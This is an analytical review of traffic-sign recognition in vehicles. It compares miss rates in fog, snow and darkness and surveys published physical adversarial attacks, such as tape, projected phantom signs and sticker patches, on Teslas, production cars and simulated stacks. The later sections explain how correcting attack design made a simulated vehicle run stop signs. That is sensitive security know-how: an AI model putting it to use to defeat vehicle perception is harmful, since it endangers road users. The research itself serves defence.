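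On these two road types, doubling the number of frames divides the misses by roughly 3.6. If that holds generally and the weather did not degrade individual frames, vehicles would have to slow by about 20% to explain the figure for moderate rain and about 30% for heavy snow. Those reductions are large but within FHWA's ranges, so slower driving is a plausible explanation.

Slower driving alone does not explain the night figure, because vehicles would have to travel at about half their daytime speed to bring the miss ratio down from 0.67% to 0.17%. Lazar and colleagues report that night driving was slower, but also that a sign lit by headlights stands out against a dark background, whereas daylight reveals clutter that can camouflage it. Lidar presumably helps too. Adding it raised the detector's average precision from 0.62 to 0.65 across all conditions, but they give no separate result for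 night and do not report how many signs a camera-only version would miss in each kind of weather.

The conditions also overlap. Heavy snow tends to fall in months with short days, so part of its low miss ratio may come from night driving. Separating the two effects would require comparing snowy and clear nights on the same kind of road, but the published table varies only one condition at a time.

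### Signs that the miss ratio leaves out

The miss ratio counts only signs that annotators have labelled. Lazar and colleagues warn that distant signs are harder to verify in the dark, so they call the night figure a lower bound. A few unlabelled signs could change it a great deal. Suppose a road has 1,000 signs and annotators label 900 of them at night. A system that misses 0.17% of those 900 misses one or two. If it also misses 20 of the 100 unlabelled signs, its true miss ratio is about 2.2%.

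The annotators labelled signs in the lidar data first. This should have helped at night, because lidar does not need daylight, but less in fog, where the lidar data are also poor. The fog figure may therefore be more of an underestimate than the night figure, although the warning covers only night, dusk and dawn.

The system can also find a sign without being able to read it. It has a separate category for signs made unreadable by blur, weathering or partial covering, so a stop sign crusted with snow apparently counts as found if the detector locates it, even if nobody could tell what it says. The ratio leaves out signs that the system misreads and signs that it reports where there are none.

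At night, a sign bright enough to find may still be too blurred to read. Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits*, photographed road signs from a moving car at 61, 122 and 152 m. People could easily read the lettering at all three distances by day, but legibility was poor at night, partly because the cameras blurred the images. Better cameras would reduce this problem.

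The definition also sets no minimum distance, so a sign detected late, at 15 m, would seem to count the same as one first detected at 150 m. Lazar and colleagues give results by distance for a separate lidar-based detector, whose average precision fell from 0.68 within 50 m to 0.20 between 150 and 200 m, but they do not break these down by weather. Their tracker can also fill a gap between two detections by drawing a line from one to the other. A vehicle on the road cannot do that until the later detection arrives.

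The worst weather is almost absent from the recordings. If every sequence was of average length, the test included about 18 hours of fog, 23 hours of heavy snow and 14 hours of heavy rain, compared with nearly 2,000 hours of clear weather. Eleven sequences had violent rain and one had hail. Test drivers tend to stay off the road in a blizzard, so a driverless taxi that kept running in one would face conditions that this test hardly covers.

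### Detectors trained only on clear days

A November 2026 study, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, seems to point to the opposite conclusion. Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear days and tested them on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night. The table gives each detector's loss in mAP@50 relative to its score on clear days.

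| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

These detectors detected cars, buses, trucks and people, not signs. Unlike vehicles, signs have reflective faces designed to shine in headlights, so the night losses may not apply to signs. The detector with the largest loss, 62.9%, scored only 0.28 on clear days, while the others scored between 0.56 and 0.68.

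Even for vehicles and people, the night figures are based on little data. The score weights all four classes equally, but the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars. YOLO11m lost 91% of its score on trucks and 22% on cars. If only cars and people are counted, its night loss falls from 54% to about 27%, which is still serious and probably a better estimate. The clear and bad-weather images also came from different collections, so different roads and cameras may explain some of the loss.

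The tiny losses in fog are hard to reconcile with Qualcomm's result, where fog was the worst weather. Nobody recorded how thick the fog was in either test. Fog also affects detection of small and distant objects the most, and a nearby car is large. All five detectors lost between 9% and 13% of their score on people in fog, while four of them lost less than 1% on cars. A sign 50 m away looks smaller than most of the people a driver has to watch for, so a detector would probably lose more on signs.

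The two studies do not contradict each other, because their training data differed. Mahin and colleagues left bad weather out of the training data to see how well detectors cope with unfamiliar conditions, whereas Qualcomm's system was trained on every kind of weather in the test. Training on matching conditions made a similarly large difference with the Indian night images.

### Sign reading on a small computer

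Qualcomm's system has lidar, which many cars lack. The 2026 tests by Mishra and colleagues used a setup closer to an ordinary driver aid, with a single camera and a $399 computer, the Jetson Orin Nano. That computer is still more powerful than many of the chips that read signs in production cars. The system runs the detector on every third frame, tracks each sign, and takes a vote among the last five readings of that sign. Once at least three readings agree on a label with enough confidence, the system keeps that label until strong evidence favours another.

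All the test videos came from night drives in India. The score is the share of sign appearances, counted frame by frame, that the system found and named correctly.

| Conditions | Correct | Average size of sign in image |
|---|---|---|
| Busy city, dry | 75.3% | 13,232 square pixels |
| Rain | 68.6% | 13,199 square pixels |
| Unlit rural road | 62.1% | 4,684 square pixels |

The signs were about the same size in the rain video as in the dry one, so smaller signs cannot explain the seven-point loss. The rural signs were much smaller, so darkness is only part of the reason for the lower score there. With one video for each condition, these differences are only a rough guide.

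The scores are also much worse than Qualcomm's, mainly because every frame counts towards them. A system that identifies a sign correctly in 62% of frames may still recognise nearly every sign at some point as the car approaches it.

Combining frames raised accuracy in the city video by 10.6 percentage points, from 64.8% to 75.3%. But when the researchers added the same tracking, voting and filtering to another detector, YOLO-TS, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.0% and its mAP@50 from 70.5% to 55.8%. The researchers attribute the lower mAP@50 to the filter and the tracker. The filter changed the labels of small objects from "advertisement" to "unknown", which affected 13.4% of YOLO-TS's boxes, and the scoring counted these changes as errors. The tracker held back 7.4% of the detections, mostly faint ones it had not yet confirmed. A sign emerging from fog would also produce faint detections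 at first, so a tracker that suppresses false alarms could delay the reading.

The delay can be roughly estimated from a 55-minute live drive, in which the computer processed 16 frames a second and ran the detector on about five of them. At the top speed of 71 km/h, the car travelled about 4 m between detector runs. The system needs three matching readings to assign a label, so the car covers at least 8 m after the first reading, or 16 m if two readings fail and it needs five. That distance hardly matters on a dry road with a clear view, but in fog it uses up part of an already short reading distance.

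### Reading distance by weather

Comparing the reading distance in each kind of weather with the distance the vehicle needs to stop would settle the dispute. *Road Sign-Aided Estimation of Visibility Conditions* (Belaroussi and Gruyer, 2015) reports an early version of this measurement, describing how far away a sign can be and still have more than an 80% chance of detection. The study used simulated fog and a detector that is now long out of date. It specified the fog by its visibility V, the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast.

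When their detector first found a sign at 100 m, the visibility was about 250 m. By the contrast law for fog, about 30% of the sign's contrast remains at that point. A detector that needs a fraction c of the original contrast can read a sign from

$$D = V\,\frac{\ln(1/c)}{\ln 20}$$

With c at 0.3, the reading distance is about 40% of the visibility. The three fog levels in *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, have visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, so this detector would read signs from 66, 40 and 20 m. At 35 mph, 66 m is enough for a moderate stop but not for a stop on a slippery road, which takes 75 m. From 40 m the vehicle can stop in time only by braking hard on dry asphalt, and from 20 m it cannot stop at the line. In all three cases the detector would still find the sign eventually, so its miss ratio could be zero.

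Tests need to measure fog density because detection may fail suddenly as fog thickens. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in increasingly thick fog. Accuracy was still close to its clear-air level at a visibility of 62.5 m but fell to chance between 15.6 and 3.9 m. The models were not reading signs, and accuracy on distant signs would probably drop in much thinner fog. But if that drop is also sudden, a single average for "fog" combines drives in which the fog did no harm with drives in which it hid every sign.

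The data for such a test are scarce. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) reports that real recordings typically have no visibility measurements, so it used artificial fog in its own tests. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) measures sign reading by distance, but only up to 30 m, which is less than a car needs for a hard stop from 35 mph. Tests of cars on sale have not provided the data either. In *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars*, Babić, Babić and colleagues (2021) drove 17 cars past signs on a closed road in Zagreb in sunshine. They recorded what each dashboard showed but not how far away the sign was.

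Companies with mapped fleets could measure the effect of bad weather much better. The map gives the position of every sign, including those no annotator could see in the recording, so a vehicle could log its distance from each sign when it first recognised it, along with its speed and the visibility measured at the roadside. Signs it never recognised would count as a reading distance of zero. If nearly all the distances in fog and snow exceeded the stopping distance for the speed and road surface, bad weather would impair a complete system only slightly. If many were shorter, even a miss ratio below 1% would not show that the system read signs early enough.

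## Do altered signs fool cars that are on sale?

To test whether an altered sign fools a production car, researchers have to drive the car past the sign and watch the dashboard. Only a handful of groups have done this, and most tested a single make of car or camera.

### Tape on a speed limit sign

The security company McAfee published the best-known test in 2020. Its researchers first designed stickers to fool their own classifier, which read signs through a webcam. They then tested the stickers on signs read by two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which used a Mobileye camera and its EyeQ3 chip. With four stickers on a 35 mph sign, the car's display showed 85. The researchers gradually used fewer stickers and found that a single strip of black tape about 2 inches (5 cm) long was enough to make the camera misread the sign. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

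The wrong number could also change the car's speed. Drivers of these Teslas could double-tap the cruise control lever to set the target speed to the limit the camera had read. When a researcher did so, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the researcher braked well before it got there. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but that figure is the difference between the real limit and the false one. The cruise control would still have slowed for a car in front.

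Mobileye played down the result. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would fool a person too, and that autonomous vehicles would supplement cameras with other data, such as crowdsourced maps. The first claim is somewhat plausible, because the tape does make the 3 look more like an 8. McAfee says many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape, but neither company measured what people read. A driver who did read 85 would probably find the limit odd, but the software in these cars evidently did not check whether it made sense for the road.

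McAfee had informed Tesla and Mobileye in autumn 2019. Neither planned to fix the existing hardware, though Mobileye said its newer cameras dealt with the problem. McAfee tried one 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera and could not fool it, but calls this testing very limited. Stumpf (2020) estimates in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable camera, all built between September 2014 and October 2016. Other carmakers used the same chip in up to 5.7 million vehicles worldwide, by Stumpf's estimate, but nobody seems to have tried the tape on those.

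### Projectors, billboards and film

Other early tests used false signs that looked like real ones. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) drove a Renault Captur past signs projected onto a screen. The car carried a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on that warns the driver but does not control the car. The device reported a sign that was projected for only 100 milliseconds. Colour made no difference, but the device ignored speed limits on stars, triangles and five other wrong shapes. It rounded some nonexistent limits down to the nearest real one, so 88 became 80. The group also flew a projector on a drone and made the device show 90 km/h on a city road with a limit of 30.

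Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues went further in *Phantom of the ADAS*. They inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Both attacks worked because the systems did not check whether the sign was a solid object in a sensible place. The network correctly recognised a picture of a sign, so neither attack depends on a weakness in pattern recognition.

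There was much less evidence that a real sign could be hidden from a production car. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) reports that a plain red film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X hid a stop sign, but an attacker would have to touch the car to put the film there. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a hiding attack on an unnamed new car that could read only speed limits. When the car drove past an altered 40 sign, the number 40 did not appear on its screen. The researchers later confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack on the car only once.

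### Four cars and three published attacks

Wang and colleagues published a much larger test in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from recent model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They agreed with the makers not to say which car is which. Car 1 recognises stop signs but not speed limits, Car 2 recognises both, and Cars 3 and 4 recognise only speed limits.

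The group chose three published hiding attacks that had already worked on detectors they were not designed for: the 2018 sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and the attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None had public code, so the group rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On their original target detectors, the rebuilt attacks hid the sign in 60.5% of frames (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% (originally 98.8%). Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

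The attacks on the cars were transfer attacks, meaning the group designed each one on substitutes for the cars' unknown networks, in this case YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They made patches for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each run started about 50 m from the sign, and the car drove at 5 mph, the limit there. An attack counted as successful if the car did not show the sign when the driver needed it. The car had to show a stop sign at some point before passing it, and a speed limit at the moment of passing, because all three cars that read speed limits show a new limit only then. Every car showed the unaltered signs in all three runs.

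Three attacks, two surrogates and five car functions make 30 combinations, each run three times. The table lists the number of runs in which the car failed to show the altered sign, and the transfer rate from each attack's original paper.

| Attack | Surrogate | Original transfer rate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
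| 2018 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 9 |
| 2019 | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 9 |
| 2019 | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| 2022 | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| 2022 | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both were against Car 2's stop sign function and worked every time. The 2022 attack had the highest published transfer rate and had reportedly worked on a production car, but it failed in all 30 of its runs.

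The figure drops from 51.6% to 6.67% partly because the original papers counted single frames in which a research detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives.

The 6.67% figure also applies to an attacker who picks the car and the patch blindly. Only two of the cars read stop signs, and two of the six stop sign patches hid the sign from one of those cars. An attacker targeting that model could rent one, try all six patches in an afternoon and put up one that worked. Against Car 2, the 2018 stickers did far better than their original transfer rate of 18.9% suggests, so a car on sale can be easier to fool than a research detector.

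Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold that year by five brands, one of which they did not test but listed to conceal which brands they did test. They also assume that all of a brand's models read signs in the same way as the one they tested.

The failed attacks on Cars 1, 3 and 4 are evidence against the common explanation that maps protect real cars from altered signs. The signs stood on a roof for an afternoon, so no map could have contained them. Whatever protected these cars was in the camera system itself.

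### How the group found spatial memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs for longer than an ordinary tracker, which typically drops an object within about 3 seconds of last detecting it. To test this, they parked a car, showed it a sign by the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds and then took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove the car past the empty spot.

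Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Car 2 kept the stop sign on its display until it had passed the spot, and then cleared it. For speed limit signs, all three cars showed the limit as they passed the spot. This happened in every run, even after a minute. Car 1 never did this. The group calls the design spatial memorization, because the car clears the sign when it reaches a place rather than when a timer runs out. They tested it only up to 60 seconds, so the cars could still have a longer time limit.

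A car that shows a speed limit only after passing the sign needs some memory of this kind, because the sign has left the camera's view by then. Such memory is optional for stop signs but sensible, because a lorry may block the camera's view of the sign for several seconds while the car waits behind it.

Spatial memory hinders hiding attacks and helps appearing attacks. Suppose a pattern never works in the first half of an approach and always works in the second half, so its per-frame success rate is 50%. If the pattern is meant to hide a sign, the car detects and stores the sign in the first half, and the attack fails on every drive. If it is meant to create a false sign, the car detects and stores that sign in the second half, and the attack succeeds on every drive.

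### Two measures for a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this into a pair of formulas. Let t be the time for which a car must detect a sign before it stores it. At speed v, the car covers a distance vt in that time, so an approach of length d contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

segments, each long enough for the car to store the sign. Let fⱼ be the chance that the attack works in segment j. A hiding attack has to work in every segment, so if the segments are independent, its chance of success is the product of the individual chances:

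$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

An appearing attack has to work in only one. It fails only if it fails in every segment, so

$$P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\left(1 - f_j\right)$$

A hiding attack must work in every segment of a drive and an appearing attack in at least one, so hiding is never easier if both have the same chance in each segment. With five segments and a 50% chance in each, hiding succeeds on 3.1% of drives (0.5⁵) and appearing on 96.9%. With two segments, the figures are 25% and 75%.

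Researchers usually measure an attack in fixed bands of distance, such as every 5 m, which need not match the segments. With n bands, each band holds m/n segments, so the formula raises the success rate of each band to that power:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}$$

For example, a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 m in the half second it needs to store a sign. A 30 m approach then has about 4.5 segments spread over six bands, so the power is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The group averaged this calculation over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table shows the results for the three hiding attacks in their strongest, white-box form. The rows by distance give the share of frames in which each attack hid a stop sign, and the last row gives each attack's calculated success rate over a whole approach.

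| Distance from the sign | 2018 attack | 2019 attack | 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| With spatial memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

A hiding attack fails if the detector reliably finds the sign in even one range of distances. The 2022 attack worked well close to the sign, but between 15 and 20 m the detector found the sign in nearly every frame. For transfer attacks, tested on six detectors they were not designed for, the average success rate also fell, from 39.1% when counted by frame to 12.6% when counted by approach.

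The same calculation changes which attacks look dangerous. The 2019 paper presented a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and as white-box attacks, the hiding one worked in about three times as many frames. When the calculation includes memory, the appearing attack succeeds more often, at 87.6% against 45.1%, and at 64.2% against 12.4% in transfer tests. Refinements to appearing attacks also matter little. One raised the per-frame success of an older attack by about 20 percentage points, but raised its success over a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

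### Does memory explain why the attacks failed?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on real cars, but the differences between their four cars do not support this. Car 1 has no spatial memory, so it should have been the easiest to fool, yet it showed the stop sign in all 18 attack runs. Car 2 has spatial memory for stop signs and is the only car that any attack fooled. It has the same memory for speed limit signs, and no attack hid one from it.

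The scoring makes it hard to judge the effect of memory by comparing Cars 1 and 2. An attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it. If a brief display was enough, a single detection would have made the attack fail on Car 1 too, even though that car stored nothing. Memory would then have made no difference to the stop sign scores, and something else would have to explain why one car resisted the attacks and the other did not. The speed limit tests can't show the effect of memory either, because all three cars that read speed limits have it.

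Success evidently depended on whether a particular patch suited a particular car's network. If every combination had the same 6.67% chance on each run, the odds of two combinations succeeding in all three runs would be less than 1 in 20,000. Tsuruoka and colleagues found something similar with their reflective patches, which worked on detectors that shared training images with the target and failed on one that did not.

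It is not known why Car 2's stop sign function was so weak. The group speculates that the car's maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or be using an older network. The first idea is plausible, because a high confidence threshold makes a sign easier to hide. But Car 1's maker could have set an equally high threshold, and only the companies can say what thresholds they chose.

In cars that have memory, it probably still explains some of the gap between results on single frames and results from drives. To measure how much, engineers would need to repeat the same runs in a car whose memory they could switch off.

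### Three runs at walking pace

With only three runs per combination, an attack that works on one drive in four has a 42% chance of failing all three, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that work occasionally. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Three runs are too few to support Wang and colleagues' argument that, because they saw no variation within any combination, more runs would be unlikely to change the results. The speed limit results are firmer as a group, because the attacks failed in all 54 runs on three cars.

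The group stopped at three because a longer session would have run into the evening, and changing light affects these attacks. Testing one car took more than two hours, since somebody had to change the patches by hand and drive back to the start each time.

The low speed matters more. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 m to the sign at 5 mph but about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so its camera gets a seventh as many frames at the higher speed. By the group's formula, this makes hiding a sign much easier at road speeds. The formula gives the white-box version of the 2019 attack a success rate of 12% at 5 mph and 74% at 35 mph, over the last 30 m and assuming the car needs one second to store a sign. A car that resists a patch at 5 mph might miss the same sign at normal speed.

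The slow runs also make the two successes against Car 2 more impressive. At 5 mph, the car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 m. If a patch had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the others, it would hide the sign for the whole distance on only a quarter of drives, and on three drives in a row less than 2% of the time. The two patches must therefore have hidden the sign from Car 2 almost continuously.

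The segments are probably not independent. A patch that works at 20 m will usually also work at 18 m, in the same light and on the same network. In the extreme case, where a patch either works or fails for the whole approach, a 50% chance per segment means a 50% chance per drive for both kinds of attack, rather than 3.1% for hiding a sign and 96.9% for creating a false one. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence, so the formulas are likely to exaggerate how hard it is to hide a sign and how easy it is to create a false one.

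The formulas also treat the share of frames in which an attack works as its chance of working in a segment, though the two can differ widely. If the detector finds the sign in every other frame of a ten-frame segment, a car that stores a sign after one detection will store it, but a car that needs ten detections in a row will not. Wang and colleagues found that one second of display was enough for the cars to store a sign, but did not determine how many missed frames the software tolerates within that second.

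Counting any detection as a failure of the attack is also a problem for stop signs, because a car may detect the sign too late to stop. The 2018 attack scored only 6.6% because the detector found the sign within the last 15 m. Beyond 20 m, the attack hid the sign in at least 99.9% of frames. A car at 25 mph that brakes hard on a dry road needs about 20 m to stop, assuming a 0.9-second reaction time. At 35 mph it needs 34 m, which is more than the whole distance in the table. A late detection still puts the right symbol on the dashboard, but a car that depended on it would not stop at the line. Late detection does much less harm for a speed limit, which takes effect only at the sign.

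### False signs on recent cars

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-car experiment. The newer evidence concerns appearing attacks, and cars performed much worse against them. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, first posted in 2023, used image generators to draw altered stop signs, and a Tesla Model 3 recognised 73% of the printed pictures as stop signs. Some of those pictures may just have looked like stop signs. When Ma and colleagues made pictures by the same method and showed them to people, 68% thought the versions with the word STOP contained a real sign, and 26% thought the versions without the word did.

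Ma and colleagues designed false signs that only 21% of people took for real. In tests published in November 2025, these signs also fooled two production cars from leading brands, appearing on the cars' displays in 97% of runs. The group drove the cars past printed posters on a sunny afternoon. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a warning sign for children crossing. The group placed the posters straight ahead of the car and to one side, and made ten runs for each arrangement while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they moved the car away and checked that its memory was clear, so that a stored sign would not count in the next run.

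This test is more careful than most earlier ones, and its result agrees with the prediction that if a car has spatial memory, it is easier to make it detect a false sign than to hide a real one from it. The test does not isolate the effect of memory, because Ma and colleagues also used a newer kind of attack that transfers unusually well. They tested only two cars and two kinds of sign, and recorded only what the displays showed. A false 5 km/h limit on the driver's display is a nuisance, but it would be dangerous if the car slowed down by itself in response.

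Neither Ma and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their cars in rain, in fog or after dark. Spatial memory should protect a real sign less in fog, because the car sees the sign later and has fewer segments in which to store it. If fog cut the approach from five segments to two and the attack still worked half the time in each, the chance of hiding the sign would rise from 3.1% to 25%.

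## Does a missed stop sign make the vehicle run it?

Researchers who tried to hide signs from production cars recorded what appeared on the dashboard. They did not test whether a car would brake on its own, so the evidence on braking comes from simulation. In their 2023 paper *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving*, Wang and colleagues tested published stop-sign attacks on a complete simulated vehicle. The attacks hid the sign from the vehicle's detector in up to 71.2% of frames, but the vehicle stopped every time.

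### 150 drives without a violation

The group tested five pairings of attack and detector, using three attacks from 2018, 2019 and 2022 that it later tried on production cars. It tested each attack on the type of detector the attack was designed to target. The researchers printed full-size altered signs, stood them beside a road on sunny days and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 m to 4 m. They divided this stretch into nine ranges and ran each detector on at least 400 frames per range to measure how often it detected the sign.

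The researchers then moved to a driving simulator, where the position of every sign is known, so they could start with perfect detections and randomly discard some to match the rates they had measured on the road. The remaining detections went to a tracker, then Apollo's planner, then the speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. For each pairing, the vehicle made ten runs at 25 mph, ten at 30 and ten at 35. The violation rate, the share of complete drives in which the vehicle passes the stop line without stopping, was zero across the 150 attacked runs.

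The 2018 stickers had the highest per-frame success rate, 71.2% against the YOLO v2 detector. The other pairings of attack and detector ranged from 5.2% to 53.3%. But 71.2% is an unweighted average of the nine distance ranges, and YOLO v2 could not detect distant signs of any kind.

| Distance from the sign | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
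| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

By the same calculation, the detector missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, so the stickers raised the miss rate by less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The stickers' near-perfect scores beyond 20 m reappear in the group's later calculation of how spatial memory affects attacks, and there too they reflect the detector's limits more than the stickers' strength.

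### Four detections to accept a sign, six misses to drop it

The other attacks did hide signs that the detector would normally have found, but the vehicle still stopped because of its tracker. This kind of tracker accepts a sign after the detector finds it in H consecutive frames, and deletes it after the detector misses it in R consecutive frames. Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, Autoware uses 3 and 5, and one research tracker uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second, Apollo's tracker drops a sign after 0.3 seconds of misses and the research tracker after 2 seconds.

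Wang and colleagues found that the tracker had always accepted the sign before the vehicle reached its braking distance. Take the 2019 attack on YOLO v3 at 30 mph, where the braking distance is about 15 m. Between 20 and 15 m from the sign, the detector found the ordinary sign in every frame and the altered one in 90.4% of frames. At 20 frames a second, the vehicle spends about seven frames in that range. If p is the chance of a detection in each frame and the frames are independent, the chance of at least four detections in a row is

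$$P = p^4\,\big[1 + 3(1-p)\big]$$

The run can start in the first frame, or in any of the next three if the frame before it was a miss. With p = 0.904, P is 86%. Some runs begin before the 20 m mark, which raises the chance to about 90%. With a 10% chance of failure per drive, ten drives in a row would succeed about a third of the time, so this rough estimate is compatible with the group's result. Once the tracker has accepted the sign, the attack is very unlikely to make it disappear, because six misses in a row at this detection rate would happen about once in a million tries.

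The same rule can also help the attacker. If an attack cuts the detection rate to 30%, the detector still finds the sign in about two of the seven frames, but the chance of four detections in a row is only 2.5%. A tracker with H = 4 would almost always discard those detections, while software that acted on a single one would usually stop the vehicle. Developers set H above 1 to keep the vehicle from braking for false detections, but this also means an attacker does not have to hide the sign in every frame.

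Both this estimate and the group's simulation treat frames as independent, which is a simplification because misses and detections tend to come in runs. At a detection rate of 30%, these runs would help the vehicle, because the few detections would more often come four in a row. At 90%, they would help the attacker, because misses would sometimes fill the whole stretch before the braking point.

Later work on other objects agrees that the timing of errors matters more than their number. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) notes that a tracker may reject detections that do not fit earlier ones, so a detection error does not always become a tracking error, though persistent errors can still break up a track. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) argues that an attack must develop consistently from frame to frame to influence the vehicle's plans.

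### Two flaws in the earlier attacks

Wang and colleagues then asked why the attacks were so weak in the frames that mattered. They found two mistakes in how the attacks' designers had simulated a vehicle's approach.

During the search for a pattern, earlier attacks chose the size of the sign in the image uniformly, so that a sign 90 pixels wide came up as often as one 30 pixels wide. On a real approach, the number of frames falls with the square of the width. To see why, suppose a vehicle starts at distance D₀ and drives at speed v with a camera that takes η frames a second. After F frames it is at distance D = D₀ − vF/η. A sign of width L then appears s = fL/D pixels wide, with f the focal length, which gives

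$$F = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{fL}{s}\right), \qquad \frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v\,s^2}$$

The second expression is the number of frames per pixel of width. Of the frames in which a sign is 20 to 100 pixels wide, 62.5% show it at less than 40 pixels, but uniform sampling gives those sizes only 25% of the weight. The group checked the formula against 30 simulated approaches at 25 mph, and the distribution of sizes matched.

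Earlier designers also made a mistake in choosing the range of distances. They set it by trial and error, and many included close-up views. Hiding the sign affects whether the vehicle stops only between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector could find the sign. Any closer, the vehicle can no longer stop at the line, and any farther, the detector would miss the sign anyway.

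Designing a pattern to work at useless distances also weakens it at other distances, because the same pattern has to work at all of them. In a simulated comparison using the 2018 method, a pattern made for a wide range of sizes hid the sign in 98.6% of frames within 5 m but in almost none between 10 and 20 m. A pattern made for a narrower range hid it in only 6.7% of frames within 5 m, but in 68.3% between 10 and 15 m and 81.1% between 15 and 20 m.

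### Violations after both corrections

The group redesigned the 2018 and 2022 attacks to correct both mistakes, printed the new signs and repeated the whole procedure with the same tracker, planner and brakes. The table gives the new violation rates. The rates for the original attacks were all zero.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack, YOLO v2 | 100% | left out | left out |
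| 2022 attack, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | left out |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average rise is about 70 percentage points. Correcting only the sizes raised the average to 20%, and correcting only the range raised it to 28%, so correcting both had a larger effect than the two separate effects added together. Getting the 10% figure also required an extra step to smooth the pattern.

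The zero in the first experiment therefore came from weak attacks, not from a safe design. The vehicle ran the same software in both experiments, and it failed once the attack concentrated on the stretch of the approach that decides whether the vehicle stops. The attack's per-frame success rate across all distances would have been a poor predictor of this failure. Averaged over the three pairings, that rate rose from 55% to 74%, while the rate within the deciding stretch rose from 31% to 69%.

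Wang and colleagues left three of the nine combinations out of the comparison because the vehicle did not reliably stop in them even for an ordinary sign. YOLO v2 found no signs beyond 20 m, even in sunshine and with no attack, and a vehicle at 35 mph needs about that distance for hard braking alone. These results are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, which lists no violations for the unattacked vehicle at any speed, so its zeros for YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph deserve little weight.

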